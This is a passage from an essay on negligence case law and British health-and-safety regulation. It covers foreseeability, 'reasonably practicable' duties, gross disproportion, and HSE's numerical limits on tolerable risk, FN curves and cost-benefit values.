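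People on both sides can quote *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*. Lord Reid said that a reasonable person "would weigh the risk against the difficulty of eliminating it", which resembles Hand's test. But he was discussing risks as small as the one in *Bolton*. He described the older rule for a "real and substantial risk" as a duty to take whatever steps were necessary to eliminate it, and he treated *Bolton* as qualifying that rule for risks that are real but small. On this account, people may ignore fantastic risks, must have a good reason for leaving small ones alone, and must eliminate substantial ones. HSE's later combination of a ceiling with a duty to keep reducing the risk below it is similar.

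A second cricket case, *Miller v Jackson* (1977), comes close to testing the ceiling. Balls from a village ground in County Durham landed among new houses several times a season. The club had already raised its fence to nearly 15 feet, and wind kept it from building much higher. Two of the three Court of Appeal judges still found the club negligent whenever a ball did damage, but a different majority refused to order it to stop playing. The club could therefore keep playing and pay for the damage, which is closer in practice to strict liability than to a ban.

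The balancing view fits more of what judges have said, especially in Australia. Since 2002, a New South Wales statute has also required courts to consider the burden of precautions and the social utility of the activity. Lord Reid's remark about substantial risks was not needed to decide *Bolton*, because the risk there was tiny. Courts have also never said how large a risk must be to count as substantial, so the ceiling, if it exists, has no numerical value. Lord Reid did count severity as well as likelihood, so a very improbable catastrophe might qualify as substantial. These cases don't settle that question, because the worst harm anyone foresaw in them was injury to a few people or damage to some property.

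### The kind of harm and the knowledge of the time

A defendant can be liable without having foreseen exactly how an accident would happen. In November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh took a tea break, leaving an open manhole under a canvas tent with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys aged eight and ten went in to explore. The eight-year-old knocked a lamp into the hole, where the paraffin vaporised and exploded. A flame shot up about thirty feet, and the boy fell in and was severely burned.

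In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy was burned in an explosion while playing with one of the Post Office's paraffin lamps. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. The House of Lords ruled for him because anyone could have foreseen that a child playing with the lamp might get burned. Lord Reid held that the lamp was "a known source of danger" and that its unpredictable behaviour was no defence. It also didn't matter that the burns were worse than anyone would have expected. The Post Office could escape liability only if the damage was of a different kind from what was foreseeable.

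Much therefore depends on how a court describes the kind of harm. The boy in *Hughes* wins if the foreseeable harm was "burns" but loses if it was "burns from spilled paraffin". Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and explosion "too fine to warrant acceptance", but the Lords gave no general rule for how specific the description should be. In *The Wagon Mound (No 1)*, pollution of the wharf was plainly foreseeable, yet the Privy Council treated fire damage as a different kind of harm.

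Courts judge whether a precaution was needed by the knowledge available at the time. In October 1947, two men went into a Chesterfield hospital for minor operations and came out paralysed from the waist down. The hospital stored its glass ampoules of spinal anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, which had seeped into two of them through cracks too fine to see. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, knew that phenol in the spine would be disastrous and had checked each ampoule for cracks, but he did not know that invisible cracks were possible.

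A strong dye in the phenol would have revealed that it was leaking into the anaesthetic, and the anaesthetist could have arranged for one simply by asking a nurse. Some other hospitals already used dye this way. Even so, in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal cleared him because competent anaesthetists in 1947 did not generally know of the danger. A British textbook first drew the profession's attention to it in 1951. Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", but added that by 1954 a hospital would be negligent if it ignored the warning.

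*Roe* shows a limit to the Privy Council's rule about easy precautions. The dye cost almost nothing, but nobody has to take even a free precaution against a danger that a competent person would not know about. The test is what such a person ought to have known, so a defendant cannot rely on personal ignorance of the literature. The test still leaves the first victims of a previously unknown danger without compensation. Denning accepted this because he feared that doctors liable for every mishap would think more of their own safety than of their patients'.

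### Foreseeability in duty, breach and remoteness

Lawyers use "foreseeable" at three points in a negligence claim, for a different purpose at each. To decide whether the defendant owed a duty of care, the court asks whether the defendant could have foreseen injury to someone in the claimant's position. In *Bourhill v Young* (1943), a woman suffered shock after hearing a motorcycle crash from the far side of a tram. The rider, who died in the crash, had owed her no duty because he could not have foreseen harm to someone standing where she was.

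For breach, the degree of foreseeability matters. The club in *Bolton* conceded that it could foresee an injury, but it was not in breach because the injury was too unlikely to require action. A lower probability is enough for remoteness, which limits the consequences a careless person must pay for. The Privy Council described the test as whether the injury was of a class or character "foreseeable as a possible result" of the negligence. A defendant who was clearly careless for some other reason may therefore have to pay for a harm that would have been too improbable, by itself, to make the conduct careless.

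In *Roe*, someone on the hospital's staff had probably jolted the ampoules carelessly. Denning thought the only consequence they could have anticipated was some wasted anaesthetic, since others would inspect the ampoules before use. He found that duty, causation and remoteness ran into one another here, and suggested asking only whether the consequence was within the risk that the negligence created. Similarly, under the American Third Restatement, defendants pay only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. The Restatement also advises judges not to use foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, because it depends on the facts of each case and so belongs to the jury. Many state courts still use foreseeability to decide duty.

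### Other people's deliberate wrongdoing

Foreseeability is hardest to apply when someone else's deliberate choice is the immediate cause of the harm. In September 1962, seven young offenders from a borstal (a youth detention institution) escaped at night from a work party on Brownsea Island in Poole Harbour. They took one yacht and damaged another. The owners of the damaged yacht sued the government, alleging that the three officers in charge had gone to bed.

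In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), the House of Lords held that the officers could owe a duty to people with property nearby that escaping boys were likely to steal or damage. Where a human act came between the carelessness and the loss, Lord Reid required that act to be very likely, not just foreseeable. In his example, which Weinrib quotes in a comment on the case, a big prize is a foreseeable result of buying a lottery ticket, but nobody would call it a natural and probable one. On an island full of boats, theft by escaping boys was easily likely enough to meet Lord Reid's standard.

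The Lords returned to the problem in *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987). Littlewoods had bought a disused cinema in Dunfermline and left it empty before demolition. Vandals broke in and started a fire, which spread to neighbouring buildings. Littlewoods had not known of earlier attempts to start fires there, and the Lords unanimously held that it was not liable. Lord Mackay relied mainly on probability, reasoning that the company had no reason to think such a fire likely enough to justify guarding the building. Lord Goff instead began from the principle that people have no general duty to stop others from deliberately causing damage, even when the damage is foreseeable.

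Lord Goff allowed exceptions. A defendant may be liable after taking responsibility for the victim's property, like a decorator who left a client's front door unlocked, so that a thief got in. A defendant may also be liable for a wrongdoer under their control, as the borstal officers were, or for a fire risk that they know trespassers are creating on the defendant's land. The same applies to someone who creates a source of danger that others can foreseeably set off. Lord Goff's example was a villager who stores fireworks in an unlocked shed, where boys find and light them. Later English courts have mostly followed his approach, so a claimant usually has to show one of these connections as well as a foreseeable crime.

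American law starts from a more open rule, section 19 of the Third Restatement, under which conduct can be negligent if it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of someone else. The ordinary test of reasonable care applies, so failing to guard against an unlikely crime can be negligent if the possible harm is grave and the precaution is easy. A deliberate crime does not automatically break the chain of causation, because the risk of that crime may be what made the defendant's conduct negligent.

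Negligent entrustment, a narrower and older American doctrine, covers a person who supplies something to a user they know, or have reason to know, is likely to handle it dangerously. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a shop sold a rifle to a man so drunk that a clerk had to help him complete the form. He shot his former girlfriend, and the Florida Supreme Court held that the shop could be liable.

Negligent entrustment is much less useful against a manufacturer that sells to the public. In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School sued the companies that had made and sold the rifle. The Connecticut Supreme Court rejected their negligent entrustment claim because the companies had no particular reason to expect misuse by their direct buyers. A claimant relying on section 19 need not show that the supplier had reason to suspect a particular customer,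 but must still persuade the court that reasonable care required the supplier to guard against misuse by strangers.

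## British courts define what is reasonably practicable, 1949 to 2011

In negligence, the injured person has to prove that the defendant should have taken more care. Several British mining and factory statutes instead required employers to make the workplace safe, and an employer who had not done so had to prove that it was not reasonably practicable. Parliament did not define "reasonably practicable", so judges had to, mostly in claims by injured workers or their families. The main decisions run from a case about a rock fall in a coal mine to the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), which concerned hearing loss in knitting factories.

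### Two rock falls

*Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) concerned a timberman, a worker who props up mine tunnels. Part of the side of an underground road, where the rock had a hidden defect, fell and killed him. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the Coal Board to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, unless it could prove that this was not reasonably practicable.

In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" was a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. It escaped liability only if it showed "a gross disproportion between them", meaning that the risk was insignificant compared to the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

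The Coal Board lost because it had never compared the risk with the sacrifice. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a summary by a legal advice organisation, more than half of the existing roads already had artificial supports, but officials had never considered whether this one could have them too. As Elliott and Appleby point out, Asquith acknowledged that the evidence about both the risk and the sacrifice was insufficient. He therefore did not have to say how large a disproportion must be to count as gross.

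Five years later, in *Marshall v Gotham Co. Ld* (1954), the House of Lords upheld the Court of Appeal's 1952 decision in favour of a mine owner. Marl, a soft clay-rich rock, had fallen from the roof of the company's gypsum mine and killed a workman. Slickenside, an unusual geological condition that nobody could detect beforehand, had caused the fall. The company had tested the roof by tapping it but had not propped it up.

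Lord Reid held that an employer must take any practicable precaution unless doing so would be unreasonable in the whole circumstances. The danger in this case was very rare. Props would have been expensive, though not prohibitively so, and would have fallen far short of protecting the miners completely. They might also have given the miners a false sense of security. Tucker, by then a Law Lord, thought a "secure" roof need not survive an earthquake or an atom bomb, but did have to withstand every known geological hazard of mining. Lord Keith doubted that comparing the risk with the sacrifice was enough to decide such a case.

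The two results are easy to reconcile, because Gotham had a system and reasons for it while the Coal Board had neither, but the tests are harder to reconcile. Elliott and Appleby observe that none of the judges in *Marshall* used the phrase "gross disproportion", although two of them referred to Asquith's judgment. Lord Oaksey asked only whether the time, trouble and expense were "disproportionate to the risk involved".

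### The 1974 Act and the burden of proof

By the early 1970s, Britain had separate safety laws for factories, mines, shops and many other workplaces. A committee under Lord Robens recommended a more unified system, and Parliament responded with the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Under section 2, employers must protect their employees' health, safety and welfare at work so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 requires them to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the way they conduct their undertakings does not expose people other than their employees to health or safety risks. A chemical company plainly owes this duty to the people living next to its plant, but it is less clear how far section 3 applies to the developer of an AI model.

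To convict an employer under either section, the prosecution must first prove beyond reasonable doubt that the employer exposed someone to a risk. Section 40 then shifts the burden of proof to the employer, but only to the lower standard of the balance of probabilities. In 2002 the Court of Appeal rejected an argument that this shift violated the presumption of innocence, partly because an employer is usually in the best position to know what else it could have done.

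In *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan & Sons* (1968), a majority of the House of Lords had already put the same burden on employers in civil claims under the Factories Act 1961. Lord Guest thought that if workers had to prove what was reasonably practicable, the Act would give them little more than negligence law did. Lord Dyson, one of the judges in *Baker*, later doubted that the burden of proof decides many cases of this kind. But it did decide *Edwards*, where neither side could say much about the size of the risk or the cost of removing it.

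Injured people cannot sue for breach of sections 2 and 3 or, since 2013, of most safety regulations. They have to sue for negligence instead. The civil courts, which decided *Edwards*, *Marshall* and *Baker*, therefore have fewer occasions to explain what "reasonably practicable" means.

### Possible risks and fanciful ones

The next important case under the Act was *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990). A contractor's employees were cleaning a paint spray booth at an Austin Rover car plant, using flammable thinner against their instructions, when a fire broke out and killed one of them. The House of Lords cleared Austin Rover because it had no good reason to expect this misuse. Lord Goff said that the likelihood of a risk must be "weighed against the means, including cost, necessary to eliminate it". Foreseeability therefore matters under the Act, as it does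 in negligence, even though neither section 2 nor section 3 mentions it.

In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the museum's air-conditioning system contained the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, and these could have drifted out to people in the street. The trustees made a different argument, that they had not exposed the public to a risk unless the bacteria had actually escaped into the air for people to inhale. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in the ruling that HSE cites, holding that the possibility of danger is enough under section 3. The prosecution therefore did not have to prove that anyone had inhaled the bacteria.

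A 1989 European directive made employers responsible for workers' safety in every aspect of their work, with a narrow exception for unforeseeable and exceptional events. The European Commission argued that British law breached the directive because the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" let employers escape liability too easily. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Justice dismissed the case, holding that the directive did not require liability without fault and that the Commission had failed to show that the British rule gave workers inadequate protection. The phrase stayed in British law, but the court did not say how much an employer had to spend to satisfy it.

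In *R v Chargot* (2008), an employee died when the dumper truck he was driving overturned and buried him under its load. The defendants complained that the prosecution had not identified what they did wrong, but the House of Lords held that the prosecution did not have to. Lord Hope reasoned that sections 2 and 3 prescribe a result rather than a way of achieving it, so an employer who fails to achieve the result must show that it could not reasonably have done more.

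Lord Hope also said that the Act was concerned only with material risks that any reasonable person would appreciate and take steps to guard against, not with risks that are "trivial or fanciful". This is close to the threshold for foreseeability in *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt*. It is also compatible with the *Science Museum* case, since a prosecutor can still rely on a danger that never materialised, provided a sensible person would not dismiss it.

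The judges in these cases did not say how bad a harm must be before a very unlikely event becomes material. HSE does not expect employers to consider hazards that are not reasonably foreseeable. It says that whether they must consider a foreseeable but unlikely event, such as an earthquake, depends on the consequences for health and safety.

### The noise in Mrs Baker's factory

Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, when she was fifteen. For the next 18 years, the noise there averaged about 85 decibels over the working day. She lost some of her hearing, and the trial judge valued the damage at £5,000. Her employer had not given her ear protectors, although it could have done so at modest cost.

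The employer relied on an official 1972 code of practice prepared by an expert committee. The code set a limit of 90 decibels for an eight-hour day, about three times the sound energy of 85. It warned that some people were more susceptible than others and that the limit was not guaranteed to remove all risk. From 1976, a British Standard also let employers estimate how many workers would lose hearing at lower levels. In 1982 Pretty Polly, another company in the case, circulated a table among its staff that put the risk of hearing damage after 40 years at 10 per cent for workers exposed to 85 decibels and 21 per cent for those exposed to 90.

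Mrs Baker claimed in negligence and under section 29 of the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". She lost at trial but won under the Factories Act in the Court of Appeal. Lady Justice Smith held that what is objectively safe cannot change with time. She also held that an employer that knew of a risk had to remove it unless the cost substantially outweighed the danger, even if the risk was acceptable under an official code.

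The UK Supreme Court reversed this decision by three to two. Lord Mance wrote that "There is no such thing as an unchanging concept of safety", so a court had to judge a workplace's safety by the general knowledge and standards of the time. By those standards, Mrs Baker's workplace was safe until new noise regulations came into force in 1990. Lord Dyson agreed, reasoning that a clear official code based on the best expert advice would usually determine which risks an employer could accept. Lord Saville agreed with both and thought the contrary view depended too much on hindsight.

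Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke dissented. They argued that a workplace now known to have damaged people's hearing was unsafe, even if everyone thought it safe at the time. Lord Clarke added that employers are better placed than workers to investigate risks and to insure against those nobody foresees. A critic quoted in Solicitors Journal's *Safety is not an 'unchanging concept'* called the majority's approach "absurd".

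This disagreement matters less when nobody could have known about the danger. The dissenters accepted that it cannot be reasonably practicable to guard against an unknowable risk, so all five judges would have excused an employer who faced one. They differed over what each side must prove. The majority would require the worker to show that the workplace was unsafe by the standards of the day, while the dissenters would require the worker to show only that it was in fact unsafe and leave the employer to prove that it could not have known.

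They also differed over how far an official code protects people who follow it. Lord Dyson said it might not protect them if, for example, heavy lobbying had weakened the code or the code had fallen behind the science, but he thought neither had happened here. Lord Kerr noted that the government had called the code "a blueprint for action" and replied that it was "certainly not a blueprint for inaction". An acoustics expert had admitted that employers wanted to know how to comply with the code, not how to avoid foreseeable harm to their workers, and Lord Kerr thought they should have asked about the harm.

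The dissent is persuasive on the facts. The risk was real, employers had the means to estimate it, and the remedy was cheap. Under *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, that would normally be enough for negligence. The majority's best answer is that ordinary employers cannot be expected to question a government committee on a technical matter. But that reasoning gives much power to whoever writes the official limit. The majority let employers rely on 90 decibels for 18 years, although the code had said the limit would not protect everyone.

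### Is gross disproportion the law?

In *Baker*, Lord Mance also criticised the idea that employers must take a precaution unless its cost is substantially disproportionate to the risk. He called this "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", because the statute only requires an employer to show that it did what was reasonably practicable. Critics of gross disproportion often quote this remark, but its weight is limited because Lord Mance had already found that the workplace was safe, so the court did not need to decide what was reasonably practicable.

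Lord Mance did not clearly have a majority on this point either. Lord Dyson adopted the two paragraphs before Lord Mance's remark but not the remark itself. Lord Saville gave only brief, general agreement. Lord Kerr said that the employer must establish a gross disproportion, and Lord Clarke relied on that part of Lord Kerr's judgment. Two judges therefore supported the gross disproportion test, one rejected it and two did not discuss it. Later in 2011, in the joined appeals of Tangerine Confectionery and Veolia, the Court of Appeal treated *Baker* as relevant to sections 2 and 3, mainly on foreseeability. According to Elliott and Appleby, the court listed the risk, the gravity of the injury and the implications of the precautions as the main factors, and again did not address gross disproportion.

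HSE still uses the test. *ALARP "at a glance"*, its staff guide, last updated in 2023, says an employer must adopt a measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate, rather than balance costs and benefits. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees would obviously be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 obviously would not.

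Such examples don't help with the cases in between, and HSE admits that there is "little guidance from the courts". Following Tucker, it believes that the greater the risk, the larger the disproportion can be before it counts as gross, but it knows of no authoritative case on the question. No court has said whether the calculation should give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, though HSE thinks it should. HSE's position is reasonable, since nobody has overruled *Edwards*, but it bases a fairly elaborate method on two short passages from 1949.

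HSE's practical reason for the bias towards safety is that estimates of cost and benefit are imprecise. If an employer has underestimated a serious risk, a rule that requires extra spending will partly correct the mistake. Elliott and Appleby reply that the rule may push British companies into irrational spending. They also argue that criminal liability should require a worse lapse than liability for damages, so the criminal standard should require less spending on safety than the civil one, not more.

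This second argument is confused, because the criminal standard of proof concerns how sure a jury must be about the facts and does not by itself determine how careful an employer must be. Section 40 weakens the argument further, because Parliament made the accused prove that a precaution was not reasonably practicable. The prosecution does not have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was. The complaint about wasteful spending is stronger, at least where the risks and costs are well understood.

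The dispute hardly matters for most everyday hazards, because HSE compares what an employer does with recognised good practice and rarely needs a calculation. It matters most for expensive measures in hazardous industries and for technologies so new that no good practice exists. In those cases, HSE staff work from first principles, and the result may depend on whether a precaution that costs somewhat more than it is worth is still compulsory.

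The nuclear industry is a current example. In August 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), commissioned by the British prime minister to review nuclear regulation, reported that many stakeholders wanted the meaning of "reasonably practicable" resolved. It thought the existing interpretation encouraged risk aversion and added cost and delay. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the taskforce's final report that November recommended that the government direct the nuclear and environmental regulators on how to interpret ALARP. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, links the recommendations to the 2011 decision and sees important consequences well beyond nuclear power. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government is taking forward all the recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end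 of 2027.

### How the duty differs from negligence

| | Negligence | Sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who proves what | The claimant proves that a reasonable defendant would have done more | The prosecution proves exposure to a material risk, then the accused proves that doing more was not reasonably practicable |
| How costs count | Courts weigh them against the risk without a fixed formula | HSE allows them to rule out a measure only if they are grossly disproportionate, but the courts have not settled this |
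| Must harm occur? | Yes | No |
| Do the defendant's means count? | Usually not | Not when deciding guilt, but they affect the fine |

Suppose a machine guard costs £30,000 and would prevent expected harm worth £20,000. Under the Hand formula, the factory can leave it off. On HSE's reading, the factory probably has to fit it, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. On Lord Mance's reading, the factory would have a much better defence, because he thought the criteria for reasonable practicability must "very largely reflect" those for negligence.

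HSE's method also differs from the marginal Hand formula because it compares every option with the present situation. HSE wants the option or combination that leaves the lowest risk without grossly disproportionate cost. The night shifts in the earlier barge example failed the marginal formula, but HSE's approach, read literally, would require them because the whole package of precautions prevents more expected loss than it costs.

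Both systems are reluctant to ask whether someone should carry on an activity at all. HSE accepts that it cannot reject a design if a business could not carry out its essential purpose without it. The question is then how to reduce that design's risks. HSE expects such situations to be rare, because most businesses can achieve their purpose in several ways.

A company cannot defend itself under the Act by showing that it could not afford a precaution. In *R v Howe* (1999), the Court of Appeal reasoned that otherwise the employees of a small company would face greater risks than those of a large one. Elliott and Appleby think public bodies should be an exception, because it makes no sense for Parliament to set a hospital's budget and also make it a crime for the hospital to stay within that budget. Negligence law also generally ignores what the defendant can afford, though courts make some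 allowance for landowners facing a hazard they did not create, such as a tree set on fire by lightning.

A defendant's knowledge does count, and knowledge often depends on resources. In *Baker*, the majority held that most employers did not have to act on noise below 90 decibels until 1990. But it upheld an earlier date, 1985, for Pretty Polly and a subsidiary of the textile group Courtaulds, because they had understood the danger sooner. The trial judge conceded that it was "not attractive" to treat companies with safety departments and medical officers more harshly than "those who wallow in relative ignorance". One of the smaller companies, which had fewer than 400 employees and apparently nobody who had even heard of the 1972 code, was given the later date.

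## British regulators put numbers on tolerable risk, 1978 to 2001

The British courts told employers to compare risk with cost, but never said how much risk was too much. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) began to answer that with figures, first for a cluster of petrochemical works on the Thames and then for nuclear power stations. By 2001 it had a scheme for every hazard it regulated, though it set numerical limits only for some risks of death.

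### From Canvey Island to the nuclear inquiries

In 1978 and 1981, HSE reported on the danger to people on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, who lived close to large stores of oil, gas and chemicals. Its experts had no record of disasters at Canvey to count, so they worked from chemical accidents and component failures elsewhere and adjusted for local conditions. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) gives the estimated chance of an accident at Canvey causing more than 1,500 deaths or serious injuries as about 1 in 5,000 a year after safety improvements. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE later based a national limit on that judgement about one existing site.

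The push to publish general limits came from the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor planned for the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". Until then, HSE recalled, experts had mostly kept such discussions to themselves, and some thought ordinary people preferred to believe there was no risk. HSE published the guidelines in 1988 and revised them in 1992, after public comment and a second inquiry, led by Michael Barnes, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point. *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended the approach to other industries in 2001.

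Nuclear regulators cannot wait for accidents to show how often they happen, so engineers trace the sequences of failures that could release radioactivity and multiply the probabilities of the failures in each sequence. In HSE's simplified example, the pumps that feed water to a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years, and the system that should then shut the reactor down fails once in 100,000 attempts. The chance of both is 1 in 10 million a year, which HSE considered remote enough to need no further precaution. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If a single event could disable both systems, the true chance would be much higher. To reduce this kind of risk, inspectors might ask for one emergency pump driven by electricity and another by steam.

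HSE also allowed for what the calculations left out. In 1988 the calculated chance of an uncontrolled release from a modern reactor was about 1 in a million a year. HSE put the real chance between that and 1 in 100,000, because nobody could fully quantify human error. It was equally cautious about software, since testers cannot try every combination of inputs to a complex program. In 1992 it thought nobody could justifiably claim that a safety program failed less often than about once in 10,000 demands. Modern British reactors therefore needed a simpler, hardwired shutdown system as a backup.

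### Three regions and three criteria

HSE sorts risks into three regions. In the top region, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the activity must change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In the bottom region, the risk is broadly acceptable, and inspectors do not usually ask for more, although the legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions remains. Risks in the middle region are tolerable, which means people accept them for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided that someone assesses them properly, keeps them ALARP and reviews them periodically. HSE added that "tolerable" does not mean everyone would agree to take the risk or have it imposed on them.

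The scheme adds a technology criterion to equity and utility, the two criteria HSE used to explain limits and cost comparisons. Equity, the right to a certain level of protection, governs the top region, and utility mostly governs the other two. The technology criterion supplements them in all three regions and calls for state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. HSE thought it unworkable on its own because it would require furniture manufacturers to install the equipment that keeps medicine factories clinically clean.

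Inspectors judge most everyday hazards against relevant good practice, which is a minimum whatever the estimated risk. HSE finds good practice in approved codes, government guidance and the standards of technical and industry bodies. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard must be there even when someone uses the machine for only a minute. However, HSE warns that a universal practice in an industry is not necessarily a good one, much as Hand had held in *The T.J. Hooper*. When a hazard is too new to have an established practice, HSE first looks for methods it can transfer from comparable hazards.

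### Limits for one person

HSE's limits on individual risk come mainly from comparisons with risks that people already run.

| Yearly chance of death | What it marks | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any substantial group of workers should face for much of their working lives | About the most that large groups of British workers ordinarily accepted |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a large plant should impose on a member of the public | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the average risk of dying in traffic |
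| 1 in 1,000,000 | The top of the broadly acceptable region, for workers and the public | About the risk of being electrocuted at home |

Only deep-sea fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced a risk above 1 in 1,000. HSE set a stricter limit for the public because radiation workers knew their risks and had some choice about them, whereas neighbours of a plant had no choice and included especially susceptible people. It chose 1 in a million as the lower boundary because a risk of that size, if it brings some benefit and people take proper precautions, does not change how they behave.

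These comparisons are a weak basis for limits that are supposed to protect rights, because they show only what risks people put up with. A miner who accepts a risk of 1 in 1,000 for wages has not shown that the risk is fair. The inquiries also show how far reasonable people could differ. Barnes wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for large plants in general but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations, partly because those stations could meet it.

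HSE said all these figures were guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, and admitted that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture and 1 in 21,000 in construction, both far below the limit for workers. Public concern often matters more than the numbers. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing companies that offered such activities to young people, even though the historical risk of death was low.

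Even the supposedly unconditional limits reflect some weighing of costs. When a developer wants to build houses near a chemical plant, HSE advises against most schemes where the yearly risk to a hypothetical resident exceeds 1 in 100,000, which is ten times stricter than the general limit for the public. HSE's reason is that refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with altering an existing plant or neighbourhood.

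HSE insisted in 1992 that Parliament and the public, not regulators, should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks, but in practice it chose most of the numbers for tolerable risk itself. That may soon change for nuclear power. According to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*, the government is taking forward a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommendation that the government itself define tolerable risk in the sector. In February 2026 the government also issued nine principles for applying ALARP, described in *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates nuclear safety.

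### Limits on large accidents

A limit on individual risk does not distinguish a series of small accidents from one disaster, so HSE also uses FN curves, which plot how often an activity is expected to kill N or more people. Suppose a site could have two kinds of accident, one that kills 50 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, and one that kills 200 and has a yearly chance of 1 in 50,000. The frequency plotted at N = 200 is 1 in 50,000. It rises to about 1 in 8,300 at N = 50, where the two frequencies are added because both accidents kill at least 50 people.

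In 2001 HSE proposed a single point as the limit for one major industrial activity, such as a chemical site, a pipeline or a railway line carrying dangerous goods. An accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The site in the example is within this limit. To judge accidents that kill more people, analysts draw a line through HSE's point on a graph with logarithmic scales:

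maximum yearly frequency of N or more deaths = (1 / 5,000) × (50 / N)^a

The exponent a sets how steeply the limit falls as the death toll rises. A slope of −1 means a = 1, and a slope of −2 means a = 2.

| Deaths (N or more) | Limit with slope −1 | Limit with slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 200 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
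| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |

A slope of −1 means that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, and a slope of −2 means that it must be a hundred times as rare. The −1 line gives no extra weight to large accidents, because 50 deaths every 5,000 years and 5,000 deaths every 500,000 years both average one death a century. At 200 deaths, the site in the example meets the −1 limit but not the −2 limit.

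HSE has mostly used the gentler slope, −1. A government advisory committee chose it for a study of the transport of dangerous substances, and HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* assumed it for chemical sites. That guidance, since withdrawn, also noted that recent research had questioned the use of explicit mathematical weights for large accidents. HSE still wants accidents that kill many people at once to count for more. A slope of −1 doesn't include this extra weight, so it has to be added elsewhere, usually by requiring companies to spend more on precautions.

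The anchor point is also less reliable than it appears. In 1992 HSE described the Canvey benchmark in the transport study as 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. The 2001 limit, also derived from Canvey, has the same frequency but applies to 50 deaths. On a slope of −1 this makes the limit ten times stricter, and HSE did not explain the change where it set out the new figure.

HSE warned that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The limit also applies to each site separately and does not cap the total risk across the country. If 100 sites each just met it, Britain could expect an accident killing at least 50 people about once every 50 years. In 1988 HSE had tried to set a limit on the total risk from nuclear power, suggesting that one considerable accident in 10,000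 years from a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. By 1992 it preferred a limit for each plant, partly because governments would approve new reactors one at a time and nobody knew how risky future designs would be.

### How much a precaution may cost

To apply the test of gross disproportion to risks in the tolerable region, HSE assigns a monetary value to preventing a fatality, which was about £1 million in 2001. This value reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, not what anybody's life is worth. An average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, so 100,000 such people would together pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites gave a value of about £1.65 million for 2008, while its cost-benefit checklist, last updated in 2024, still lists £1,336,800 at 2003 prices.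 HSE doubles the value for deaths from cancer.

The benefit is then multiplied by a disproportion factor. At the Sizewell B inquiry, HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of hazardous installations, HSE similarly asks for a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, near the broadly acceptable region and at least 10 at the boundary with unacceptable risk. Between these two points, it leaves the factor to professional judgement.

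The worked example in HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* concerns a chemical plant with 25 years left to run and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340.

| Harm | Number of people | Value for each | Expected benefit of prevention over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
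| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

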